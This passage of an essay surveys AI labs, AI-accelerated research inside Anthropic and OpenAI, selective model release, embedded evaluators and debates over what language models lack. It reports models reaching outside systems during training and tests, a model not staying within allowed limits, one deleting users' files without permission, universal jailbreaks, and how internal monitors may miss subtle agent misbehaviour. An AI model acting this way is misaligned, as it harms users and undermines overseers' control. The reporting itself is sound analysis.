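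Patel then cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 to 6 billion a year on experiments. That figure excludes the cost of serving users, so the first part of Sutskever's argument doesn't apply to it. If SSI spread its $3 billion over three years and spent all of it on computing, it would have $1 billion a year, a fifth or less of OpenAI's estimated spending on experiments alone.

Sutskever's answer was that OpenAI's budget is fragmented, because it works on many things at once, such as images and sound as well as text. A company that spends R a year on k equally large lines of research gives each of them R/k. If SSI spends S on a single line, the two are equal when

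k = R/S = 5.5/1 = 5.5

SSI could match OpenAI on its chosen problem if OpenAI divided its experiments among six or more unrelated lines of research and SSI had only one. OpenAI probably has that many, but its experiments on images and text may well help each other. OpenAI can also move computers to one project if that project starts to look decisive, while SSI can't concentrate its computers any further.

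His argument fitted Anthropic better, at least at first. In the first half of 2025, serving took up to 44 per cent of Anthropic's computing, leaving about $1.2 billion for research, training and internal use. SSI's $3 billion could have matched that rate of spending for more than a year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly five times as much on those activities, almost twice what SSI had raised in total by the time of the interview. Serving had grown more slowly than research, while his argument depends on it growing faster.

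SSI may have more computing per employee, though. It has about 50 employees, so $1 billion a year would buy $20 million of computing for each. Anthropic has about 5,300, which works out at about $2.2 million each, or $11 million per researcher assuming, as a guess, that one in five employees does research. SSI's researchers may therefore spend less time waiting for computers, although a very large experiment depends on the company's total computing.

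Sutskever argued that proving a new idea takes fairly little computing. He recalled that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips, which he reckoned equal to about two of today's. Patel was not convinced, and asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which was the next transformer without testing them at a large scale.

One common solution is to test many ideas cheaply and keep only the best. Suppose a laboratory has 64 ideas and spends one unit of computing on each. It keeps the better half, spends two units on each of those, and carries on halving the number of ideas and doubling the computing until one idea gets 64 units. Each of the seven rounds costs 64 units, so the total is

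7 × 64 = 448 units

Testing all 64 ideas at full size would take 64 × 64 = 4,096 units, about nine times as much. The saving is large, but it depends on small tests ranking the ideas correctly, and a method like the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale, might be eliminated in the first round. Sutskever's defense against this is research taste. He told Patel that a researcher needs a "top-down belief" about how things must work to decide whether to keep going when an experiment fails. Such a belief has served him very well before, but it could equally keep someone working on a bad idea for years, as Lenat did on Cyc.

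### SSI's record

SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). On 27 July 2026 it announced a partnership with Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used in AI. Nvidia called its investment "substantial" without giving an amount (NVIDIA, 2026), but Singh, FutureSearch and Globes all put it at about $5 billion. That would bring the total raised to $8 billion, although Globes gives $7 billion. SSI has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv.

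The partnership gives SSI about ten times as much computing power, using Nvidia's newest systems. Sutskever said that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expects SSI to have about 0.29 gigawatts in 2028, less than a sixth of what OpenAI said it had in 2025.

Nvidia invested after getting what it described in its announcement as "rare access" to SSI's research. This is about the only sign that a technically knowledgeable outsider has seen the work and liked it. But Nvidia sells chips, and Globes suggests that SSI will probably spend the money on them. If Nvidia gets much of its investment back as sales, it can invest with less confidence in the research.

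In August 2026 it looked as if SSI might finally release a model. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to launch its first model that month. Later in August, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just been given access to a model that would be the most important release of the year. He didn't name it, but his firm is also an investor in SSI, and according to 机器之心, people online quickly concluded that the model was Sutskever's. Globes repeated claims that it could change its own weights while reading a document. SSI did not confirm the launch plan, that the model was its own, or that it had this ability.

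According to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026), SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration by 14 November, 29 months after it was founded, and the updates page on its website showed nothing newer than the Nvidia partnership. In August, FutureSearch put the chance of any release or announcement in 2026 at 38 per cent. It now puts it at 5 per cent. It gives a 42 per cent chance that SSI will still have shown nothing by the end of 2028, which it considers the most likely single outcome.

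SSI also faces some market pressure. Globes reports that some investors are thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said that the answer would reveal itself. He can leave the question open only as long as investors accept that, and they have little evidence to judge by besides his reputation and whatever he shows them privately.

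### AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence

Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs, short for Advanced Machine Intelligence, in Paris. In March 2026 the company raised about $1 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that it was starting with fundamental research and, unlike an ordinary AI start-up, would not have a product in three months or revenue in six. Unlike SSI, it plans to publish papers and much of its code.

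LeCun's bet is that a machine should learn how the world works by predicting what will happen in it, without predicting every detail. Nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move, and a system that tries to will waste most of its effort. His method, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), uses a network f that turns a piece of video into a much shorter description. A second network, g, takes the description of what has happened so far, x, and an action, a, and predicts the description of what comes next, y. Training reduces

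error = ‖g(f(x), a) − f(y)‖²

The system can reach zero error without learning anything if f gives every video the same description. Training therefore needs some safeguard that keeps the descriptions of different videos different.

The best-known test of the idea is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's colleagues at Meta published in June 2025. Meta, which gets most of its revenue from advertising, paid for the research. The model learned from over a million hours of video, and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the desired result, it controlled a robot arm by choosing the actions whose predicted outcome was closest to that picture. In laboratories that were not in its training data, it picked up and moved unfamiliar objects successfully about 65 to 80 per cent of the time. This is impressive for so little practice with robots, but it's a long way from general intelligence.

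David Silver led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised about $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5.1 billion. Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in 2025 that systems trained on human data will mostly be limited to what people already know, and that the next systems should learn mainly from their own experience.

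Silver has stronger evidence for his approach than LeCun has for his, but it comes from a narrower field. In 2017 his team at DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play Go without using any human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A computer can simulate Go perfectly and determine who won, which isn't true of most jobs. If each attempt at a real-world task took an hour, 4.9 million attempts would take one machine about 560 years. Ineffable will need very good simulations, a method that learns from far fewer attempts, or many copies working at once, which would be much like releasing a product.

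Both companies are about a year old, and neither has shown a general system that anyone could compare with Claude or GPT. The main results behind both companies' approaches came from inside Meta and Google, whose other businesses paid for the research. So we can't yet learn much from these two laboratories about research without products, but their founders' earlier work shows that a company with products can pay for research that has little to do with those products.

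Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati started, has taken a middle course. It raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation and sells Tinker, a service that lets researchers and developers adapt existing models. Selling Tinker gives it some revenue and some contact with users without first having to build a model that can compete with GPT.

### Google before ChatGPT

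Google is the best example of a company that had the technology but did not release it. Its researchers had invented the transformer, and in January 2020 they described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. Daniel De Freitas, who led the project, wanted to release it, and so did Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors. Google refused, and in 2021 both men left to found the chatbot company Character.AI.

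In May 2021 Google announced Meena's successor, LaMDA. It had 137 billion parameters, and training it took about 3.5 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than GPT-3. Google also paid people to rate LaMDA's answers and tuned it on the ratings, much as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Google therefore had most of what went into ChatGPT more than a year before ChatGPT came out. But the public couldn't use LaMDA until August 2022, when Google began letting small groups try it in a few limited demonstrations.

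Google had reasons to wait before releasing a chatbot. Jeff Dean, its head of AI, told staff in December 2022 that Google had more to lose than a start-up if a chatbot made things up, because people expect correct answers from Google. Google also had less to gain, because it earns most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers the question directly leaves less room for them.

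By waiting, Google lost the lead in a new market to ChatGPT, which became the best-known chatbot. It also lost researchers. All eight inventors of the transformer had left by the end of 2023, and in 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought Shazeer back. Google had rushed to answer ChatGPT with its own chatbot, Bard, and a February 2023 advertisement for Bard included a mistake about a space telescope. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

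Most of that damage didn't last. The shares had recovered by May, and search revenue rose from $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024, despite ChatGPT. Google also kept its ability to build leading models. Gemini 3, released in November 2025, did so well that Altman told OpenAI's staff to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT. By then Google had been behind for about three years, which would be a serious handicap if the first company to reach AGI gained a lasting advantage.

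Google caught up because it had hundreds of billions of dollars from search, had designed its own AI chips since 2015, and could see how people used ChatGPT. Its case suggests that a company can keep a particular system private for years and still build a competitive one later, provided it has another source of income. That gives little reason to think that a company with no product at all, like SSI, could do the same.

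DeepMind's situation was closer to SSI's. Google bought it in 2014, and for years it lost hundreds of millions of pounds annually while having no consumer product of its own. During those years it built AlphaGo and AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won two of its researchers a share of a Nobel Prize. This is good evidence that a laboratory that doesn't have to serve customers can do excellent research for a long time. But DeepMind's freedom depended on Google, which merged it with its other main AI group in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, to build Gemini. DeepMind had published freely for years when it had no product of its own, but it became more secretive once it had one to protect. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that it had begun to delay its most commercially sensitive papers by six months.

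## Progress inside companies before release

DeepMind's delays kept its methods from competitors, but anyone could still use Gemini. A company can go further by keeping a finished model to itself for a while and using it to build the next one. AI could then advance out of public view even in small steps with known methods, because the developer would already be using a better model by the time each one reached customers. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their own research AI was doing, which give some idea of how far this has gone.

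### How a model helps to build its successor

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing code, setting up the computing systems and overseeing training. Research includes deciding what to try.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mixture of training data would improve the next model. An AI agent writes the code to prepare the mixture, trains a small model on it, fixes whatever breaks overnight, and compares the result with that of the old mixture. The researcher reads the comparison and decides whether to run a larger test. If the new mixture passes, the company uses it to train the next model. That model can handle longer tasks with fewer mistakes, so it does more of the routine work on its successor. Models can improve this way without changing their own weights or anyone discovering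 a new principle of learning.

People still make the decisions at the beginning and end of this process. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The company sorted its agents' work into six phases, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. Between January and August, agents did more in every phase but rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

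It is hard to tell whether models are getting better at choosing what to research. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests judgment about AI safety research. Zvi reports that scores have fallen over time, in some cases to below chance, when models can't exploit a shortcut. This may be because the questions come down to opinion, in which case a model that disagrees with the people who wrote them isn't necessarily a worse researcher.

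### What the companies measured

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is AL4 on a scale from Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. The scale starts at AL0, where AI plays no part in the work. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least AL3, where AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. None had reached AL5, where the system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution by itself.

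Anthropic worked out the 26 per cent figure from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for measuring how much work AI leads, and that using AI to evaluate AI's work could introduce errors. AI's share also depends heavily on which work is counted. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May, so a company could truthfully claim that AI does most of its programming while people still direct most of its research.

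OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements, and a system that succeeds at some tasks of that length may fail at many others. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

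Its figures show a rapid change in how researchers work. In June, OpenAI's agents put in less total effort than its researchers did, but by the September report they were logging 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 of computing a day on them, at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. These figures measure effort and spending, so four agents that pursue the same bad idea count as four times as much effort as one, even though they produce no more knowledge.

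OpenAI published more graphs on 18 November. Agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They did best at monitoring training runs, at 79 per cent, and failed about 75 per cent of complex programming tasks involving inference. If a project consisted of five independent tasks and agents finished each one unaided 46 per cent of the time, they would get through the whole project unaided only about 2 per cent of the time:

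0.46⁵ ≈ 0.02

The same agents can be far more useful when a person steps in after each failure. This helps explain how OpenAI gets so much from them yet still describes people as central to its research.

The November report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), separates research inputs, such as spending on agents compared with spending on staff, from outputs, which are lines of code changed, experiments run, and results on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Only the last comes close to measuring progress in AI, because a company can write more code and run more experiments without learning more.

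OpenAI has a separate index of how much a model can contribute to building better successors. GPT-5.6 scored 16.2 points higher on it than GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. The gain is of little use to outsiders, who don't know how much each point speeds up research.

### How much faster research becomes

The parts of research that AI does not speed up limit the overall gain. Suppose, loosely following Anthropic's figures, that AI makes 26 per cent of the work ten times as fast and another 64 per cent twice as fast, and leaves the remaining 10 per cent alone. The work would then take

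0.26/10 + 0.64/2 + 0.10 = 0.446

of the time it used to, so the team would be about 2.2 times as fast. (The speeds are invented.) Even if AI did the first two parts instantly, the team could not become more than ten times as fast, because the last tenth would take as long as before.

When a team works faster, its progress speeds up by less, because its experiments still have to wait for computers. Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree about how much this matters. Anthropic, which announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, estimated that doubling its overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed with the model, or roughly a fortyfold gain. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, doubted that the model had made people four times as productive, but thought that speeding up researchers' work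 about fivefold would be enough to double progress.

The size of this disagreement is easier to see with a simple formula. Suppose that

speed of progress = (productivity of researchers)^a

with the amount of computing fixed. Anthropic's estimate implies that a is about 0.19, and Redwood's that it is about 0.43. If researchers really had become four times as productive, progress would be about 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's. So two organizations could agree completely about how much AI helps a researcher and still disagree about whether an important threshold was close.

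Results from the models themselves are also ambiguous. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Mythos Preview scored about 161 on the Epoch index, eight points more than Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. At Anthropic's previous pace of 15.7 points a year, that gain would have taken about six months. When Anthropic fitted trends that changed pace at a chosen model, progress became 4.28 times as fast if the change came at Opus 4.6, but only 1.86 times as fast if it came one model earlier, at Opus 4.5. A single strong model can make a recent trend look very steep, and Mythos Preview might have been strong because Anthropic trained it with more computing power.

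In September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace. In November, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. These findings may not conflict, because METR's range starts at 1.3 times and capabilities can advance faster when a company buys more computers, whoever does the research.

Some direct evidence also suggests that current models fall short of a good researcher or engineer. Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. But such tests may soon have little left to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

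### When the loop would sustain itself

AI can speed up research without starting a runaway process. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining, meaning that it would not keep accelerating progress by itself. This depends on whether AI becomes more helpful faster than the next improvement becomes harder to find:

time for next model = time for this model × (growth in work needed / growth in research speed)

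Suppose the current model took six months and the next requires 50 per cent more work. If the current model makes research 20 per cent faster, the next one will take

6 × 1.5/1.2 = 7.5 months

AI has helped the company, since the next model would have taken nine months without it, but progress is still slowing. To keep its old pace, the company would have to hire more researchers or buy more computers. If the current model instead makes research 80 per cent faster, the next one will take five months. If development time keeps falling by the same ratio, the model after that will take a little over four months, and each later model will take less time than the one before.

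Measurements from 2026 can't easily distinguish these two cases, because AI companies were also buying far more computers. A company whose loop was not self-sustaining could produce models at an accelerating rate as long as its investors or customers kept paying for the hardware. The ratio could also change with the abilities of each new model. Agents that always abandon a task halfway save people little time, but once they can finish it reliably, people can stop working on it altogether.

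### Anthropic's warning to investors

On 2 November 2026, a week after first filing its share prospectus, Anthropic filed an amended version, *S-1/A-1*, with a new risk warning. In the passage Zvi quotes, Anthropic warns that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions Anthropic intends to take as its models become more capable.

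*Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, gives the fullest account of the new passage. Anthropic based the warning on internal measurements and on what it expected of its next generation of models. It had not found that any existing model crossed the threshold, but it was still assessing the data. Even if it became technically possible for Claude to design new leading models without meaningful human supervision, Anthropic did not expect to be able to allow this safely. It was considering a policy change to keep people in control of the work.

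Companies have reasons to put frightening possibilities in a prospectus. Investors can sue a company for failing to disclose a serious risk, so lawyers tend to include anything plausible. Such a warning is also good advertising, because it implies that the company may be about to build something extraordinary. According to Zvi, the first version of Anthropic's prospectus already presented "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, as the core of the company's business plan, and claimed that the company would lose to its rivals otherwise.

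Anthropic also said that it had failed to notice a large increase in the speed of its research while it was happening, and that this could happen again. This admission is harder to explain as advertising. If a company with all the records can recognize an acceleration only afterwards, people who see its models months later will have even less warning. The loop could therefore become self-sustaining some time before anyone, including the developer, knows.

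### How release became selective

In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had models with similar hacking abilities but released them differently. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organizations, reportedly including the National Security Agency. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public and relied on safeguards to make it refuse dangerous requests, except from users it had vetted. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) considered GPT-5.5 the most capable model at individual hacking tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). It did about as well as Mythos, or slightly worse, on a full simulated attack.

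AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards on many subjects. OpenAI said it fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly check the final version before release. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to sell. Altman implied that Anthropic's restrictions were partly due to "fear-based marketing", since a company that wants sole control of AI can justify it by frightening people.

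The American government then asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about hacking. Customers later regained access. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at first, so that officials could assess the model's capabilities. OpenAI released it to everyone else on 9 July, about two weeks later.

OpenAI itself decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that the company had shelved it. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was allowed to do. The public went straight from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

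Companies rarely announce when they start using a model, so most estimates of the gap between internal use and public access are minimums. The starting date for GPT-4 comes from OpenAI's later account of the model's training, and the one for o1 comes from the press reports about Q*.

| Model | First known inside the company or with selected users | Wider access | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Early version trained by August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
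| o1 | November 2023, if Q* was its forerunner | September 2024 (preview) | Nearly 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, selected organizations | Still restricted when GPT-5.5 went on sale | Not known |
| GPT-5.6 | Late June 2026, trusted partners | 9 July 2026 | About 2 weeks, plus any earlier internal use |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August 2026, internal use | 3 September 2026, selected customers | At least 27 days |
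| GPT-6.1 Astra | By September 2026, internal tests | None | No public release |

These dates don't show that companies are holding models back for longer. GPT-4 went unreleased for seven months when hardly anyone was discussing AI that builds AI. But a month's delay matters more now because models improve faster. At 15 points a year on the Epoch index, a company that keeps its best model private for two months has a model about 2.5 points better than the one it sells. A large jump, such as the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, can create a much bigger gap at once.

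Competition limits how much of this progress stays private. Anthropic could keep Mythos from the public, but OpenAI was selling a model nearly as good at hacking. Most progress would leave public view only if several companies held back their best models at about the same time, or if one got far ahead of the others. OpenAI may have been moving in that direction in the autumn of 2026, when it published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released.

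### Harm before release

OpenAI's policy of releasing models step by step assumes that a weak system will do only limited damage while people learn from it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that, in 2026, models reached outside systems while still in training, under test or in internal use. The best-known case was the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. In October, agents also attempted exploits on Epoch AI's website during an alignment evaluation run by an outside company.

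None of these incidents required a product launch. A developer testing whether an agent can break into computers must give it computers to attack, and if the barriers around the test fail, the agent can reach other people's systems. Internal use carries a similar risk, because agents need access to real code and real computers to do useful research. A review just before public release is too late to prevent such harm, which is presumably why OpenAI now also requires one before its employees use a model for practical work.

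The scale of internal use also makes supervision difficult. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agents carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. Out of more than a billion decisions, that makes

1,000,000,000 / 47,000 ≈ 21,000

blocked actions in a month. A second system looked for problems afterwards. It flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000. These numbers can't tell anyone how many actions were actually dangerous. The monitor may have blocked some harmless ones and let some harmful ones through, and the more subtle an agent's misbehavior, the less likely it is to be among the 50.

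### Whether release is still where developers learn

A company with 30,000 agents at work can learn a lot about them without any customers. It can see them fail on long tasks, take risky shortcuts or get past a barrier, and it has complete records of what they did. Internal use was largely missing as an option in Brockman's old debate about whether to keep a system out of the real world until it was finished. It gives a system real work, with real consequences, before the public can use it.

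But employees are a poor substitute for the public in some ways. They mostly do research and programming, know what the models can't do, and rarely try to misuse them. Ordinary users of GPT-5.6 reported that it had deleted their files without permission. An OpenAI employee replied that such incidents were very rare and came from unsafe configurations. But people outside a laboratory do use unsafe configurations, and a developer that watches only its own experts may not find out what happens when they do.

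Outside specialists found other faults before release. AISI discovered universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 "within hours", as it had in GPT-5.5, and OpenAI said it had dealt with them before releasing the model. So public release is one of several ways to learn about a system, and probably not the best way to find its most dangerous faults.

Progress before release does more to weaken the claim that release gives society time to adapt. People can't get used to a model they have never heard of. If AI is also speeding up research inside the companies, the next two models are already changing what the public will have to adapt to while it is still learning from the current one. Companies could reduce this problem by publishing what their internal models can do, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to. But people learn much less from reading that Claude leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's research than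 from working with the model themselves.

### Putting outsiders inside the companies

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had warned about companies' hidden internal use of AI in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues. The paper describes two main dangers. A company might use AI to automate its research and lose control of a system whose goals differed from the company's, while no one outside could see how much faster the research was moving. Or the company might keep control and gain enough power from its private systems to undermine democratic government.

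Stix and colleagues pointed out that governments regulate other dangerous work, such as research on pathogens, long before there is anything to sell. They recommended that AI companies extend their safety policies to internal use, decide which people and systems may use a powerful model and for what, and tell governments enough to prepare for emergencies. In 2025, their argument depended on a forecast. A year later, some of what they described had happened on a small scale, although none of the incidents involved a company losing control of its whole research program.

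In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring in evaluators from several independent organizations. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes giving them access to processes, systems and data comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. They would check safety practices, report incidents, and track measurements such as the share of research that Claude leads. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. By November OpenAI had announced an arrangement that Zvi calls "somewhat embedded evaluators".

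Embedded evaluators could see things that testers of a finished model can't, including a model's first weeks of internal use and any sudden increase in the speed of research. They also partly resolve the conflict between secrecy and public scrutiny, since a few trusted outsiders can examine a system without the company releasing it publicly. But seeing a danger does not give them the power to stop it. Zvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as a commitment to host the evaluators whatever its rivals do, but to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

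According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it.

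Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable justification if the danger is that AI research is moving too fast, but it also protects Anthropic's lead. The more an evaluator learns about what speeds up research, the more of the report the company will have reason to withhold.

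## Whether current methods lack something essential

AI agents that speed up research inside a company may not bring AGI closer if the methods they are improving lack something essential. Thirty thousand agents might perfect the wrong kind of system, though one of them might also discover what is missing.

Several prominent researchers have said what they think language models lack. Their criticisms are easy to confuse, but the researchers disagree about some basic facts.

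### Four diagnoses

Sutskever thinks the problem lies in generalization, or how much learning one thing helps with another. He asked Patel to imagine two students, one who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and another who practices for only 100 hours and also does very well. They agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are a more extreme version of the first student, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

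Like Byrnes, Sutskever doubts that inherited knowledge explains why people learn so quickly. He makes an exception for vision and movement, and recalls that at five he could recognize cars well enough to drive. But people also reliably learn mathematics and programming, which their distant ancestors didn't need, so he infers that people have a better way of learning.

Part of what current methods lack may be a value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, while a model trained in the simplest way gets no feedback until the final result. Sutskever doesn't regard a value function as the missing principle, though, because he thinks anything done with one can also be done without it, only more slowly. He declined to describe the principle, but his remark in July 2026 that SSI had research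 worth scaling up suggests he thinks he has found at least part of it.

LeCun thinks language models lack a model of the physical world to plan with, which he hopes JEPA can learn from video. One of his arguments is about data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimated in 2024 that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × (2 × 10⁷) ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

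A large language model of that time learned from about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, so the child had received more than fifty times as much data. Sutskever told Patel nearly the opposite, that a five-year-old has seen little, mostly the inside of one house. They could both be right about the quantities, because hours of looking at the same kitchen provide many bytes but little variety. But LeCun wants to give machines different data, while Sutskever wants them to learn more from the data they get. Blind children support Sutskever's view, since they learn to speak and reason without any of those 10¹⁵ bytes.

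LeCun also argues that errors accumulate. If each token has a chance e of taking an answer off course, the chance that it is still on course after n tokens is

(1 − e)ⁿ

which approaches zero as the answer gets longer. This assumes that a model can't notice a mistake and go back, which reasoning models often do. LeCun was unmoved in September 2026, when he again said that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence.

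François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, thinks current systems are bad at acquiring new skills. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill by itself is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy it with enough practice or built-in knowledge. What matters is how efficiently a system turns these into new skills. Leaving out the details of his formal definition,

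intelligence ≈ skill at unfamiliar tasks / (built-in knowledge + practice)

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver, now at Ineffable Intelligence, and Sutton argue for systems that learn by acting over long periods. Their rewards would come from what happens, such as a student's exam results, without a person first judging whether the advice sounded good, because people can't reward an idea whose value they don't see. Their main example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated another 100 million by trying to prove statements and having a program check the results. Later in 2025, Sutton said in an interview that language models have no real goal and get no feedback on whether they were right about the world.

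| | What is missing | What would refute the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | A way of learning that generalizes as well as people do | A model becomes reliable at an unfamiliar job after about as much practice as a person needs |
| LeCun | A learned model of the physical world to plan with | A language model without a separately trained world model does the housework in a home it has never seen |
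| Chollet | Efficient acquisition of new skills | Nobody can think of tasks that ordinary people find easy and AI finds hard |
| Silver and Sutton | Learning from the results of its own actions | A model trained only to imitate people makes discoveries far beyond what people knew |

In December 2024, Chollet himself proposed the test listed in his row. Silver and Sutton's claim has become difficult to test because every leading developer now follows part of their advice by combining imitation with reinforcement learning. Byrnes's argument for a small private team requires at least one of the four to be right, and the problem to be one that the large companies can't easily fix.

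### Chollet's puzzles

Chollet published the first version of his test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), with his 2019 paper. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to apply the same rule to a new grid. For example, one grid might contain three shapes, and its partner only the largest of them, moved to the bottom edge. A second pair might follow the same rule with five shapes. Most people soon see that the rule is to keep only the largest shape and move it to the bottom.

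Every cell of the answer has to be right. A 10 × 10 grid in ten colors has 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions, so a random guess will almost certainly fail. The tasks use only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry, but each task has its own rule. Chollet intended this to limit how much scaling would help, because training a model on more text should not help it find a rule that the text doesn't contain.

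The ARC tasks remained hard for AI models for about five years. GPT-3 solved none of them, and GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, scored 75.7 per cent within the contest's computing limit and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had included public ARC tasks in the model's training.

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its tasks combine several rules or use symbols whose meaning depends on context. At least two people had solved each task within two attempts. In May 2025 the leading models scored about 3 per cent. By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting 95 per cent, although this is the company's own figure.

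New ideas have brought some progress on the ARC puzzle tests. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, built a network with only 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer. In 2025 it scored 45 per cent on the first ARC test and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, better than most large language models at the time. But it was trained for such puzzles and can't do anything else.

Software built around a model also helped. In December 2025, ARC Prize tested a program by the start-up Poetiq that had Google's Gemini 3 Pro propose a rule, check it against the example pairs and try again. The score rose from 31 to 54 per cent, and the cost rose from $0.81 to about $31 a task.

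Training probably contributed the most. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3, in its written reasoning, matched the numbers in ARC's files to the right colors, although nobody had told it that the numbers stood for colors. It had evidently learned a good deal about ARC from its training data. The tasks used for scoring were secret, so this wasn't cheating, but it is the kind of practice that Chollet's definition of intelligence puts in the denominator. Under that definition, a thirtyfold rise in score shows an increase in intelligence only if practice rose less than thirtyfold, and developers don't publish how much practice their models get.

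### The games of ARC-AGI-3

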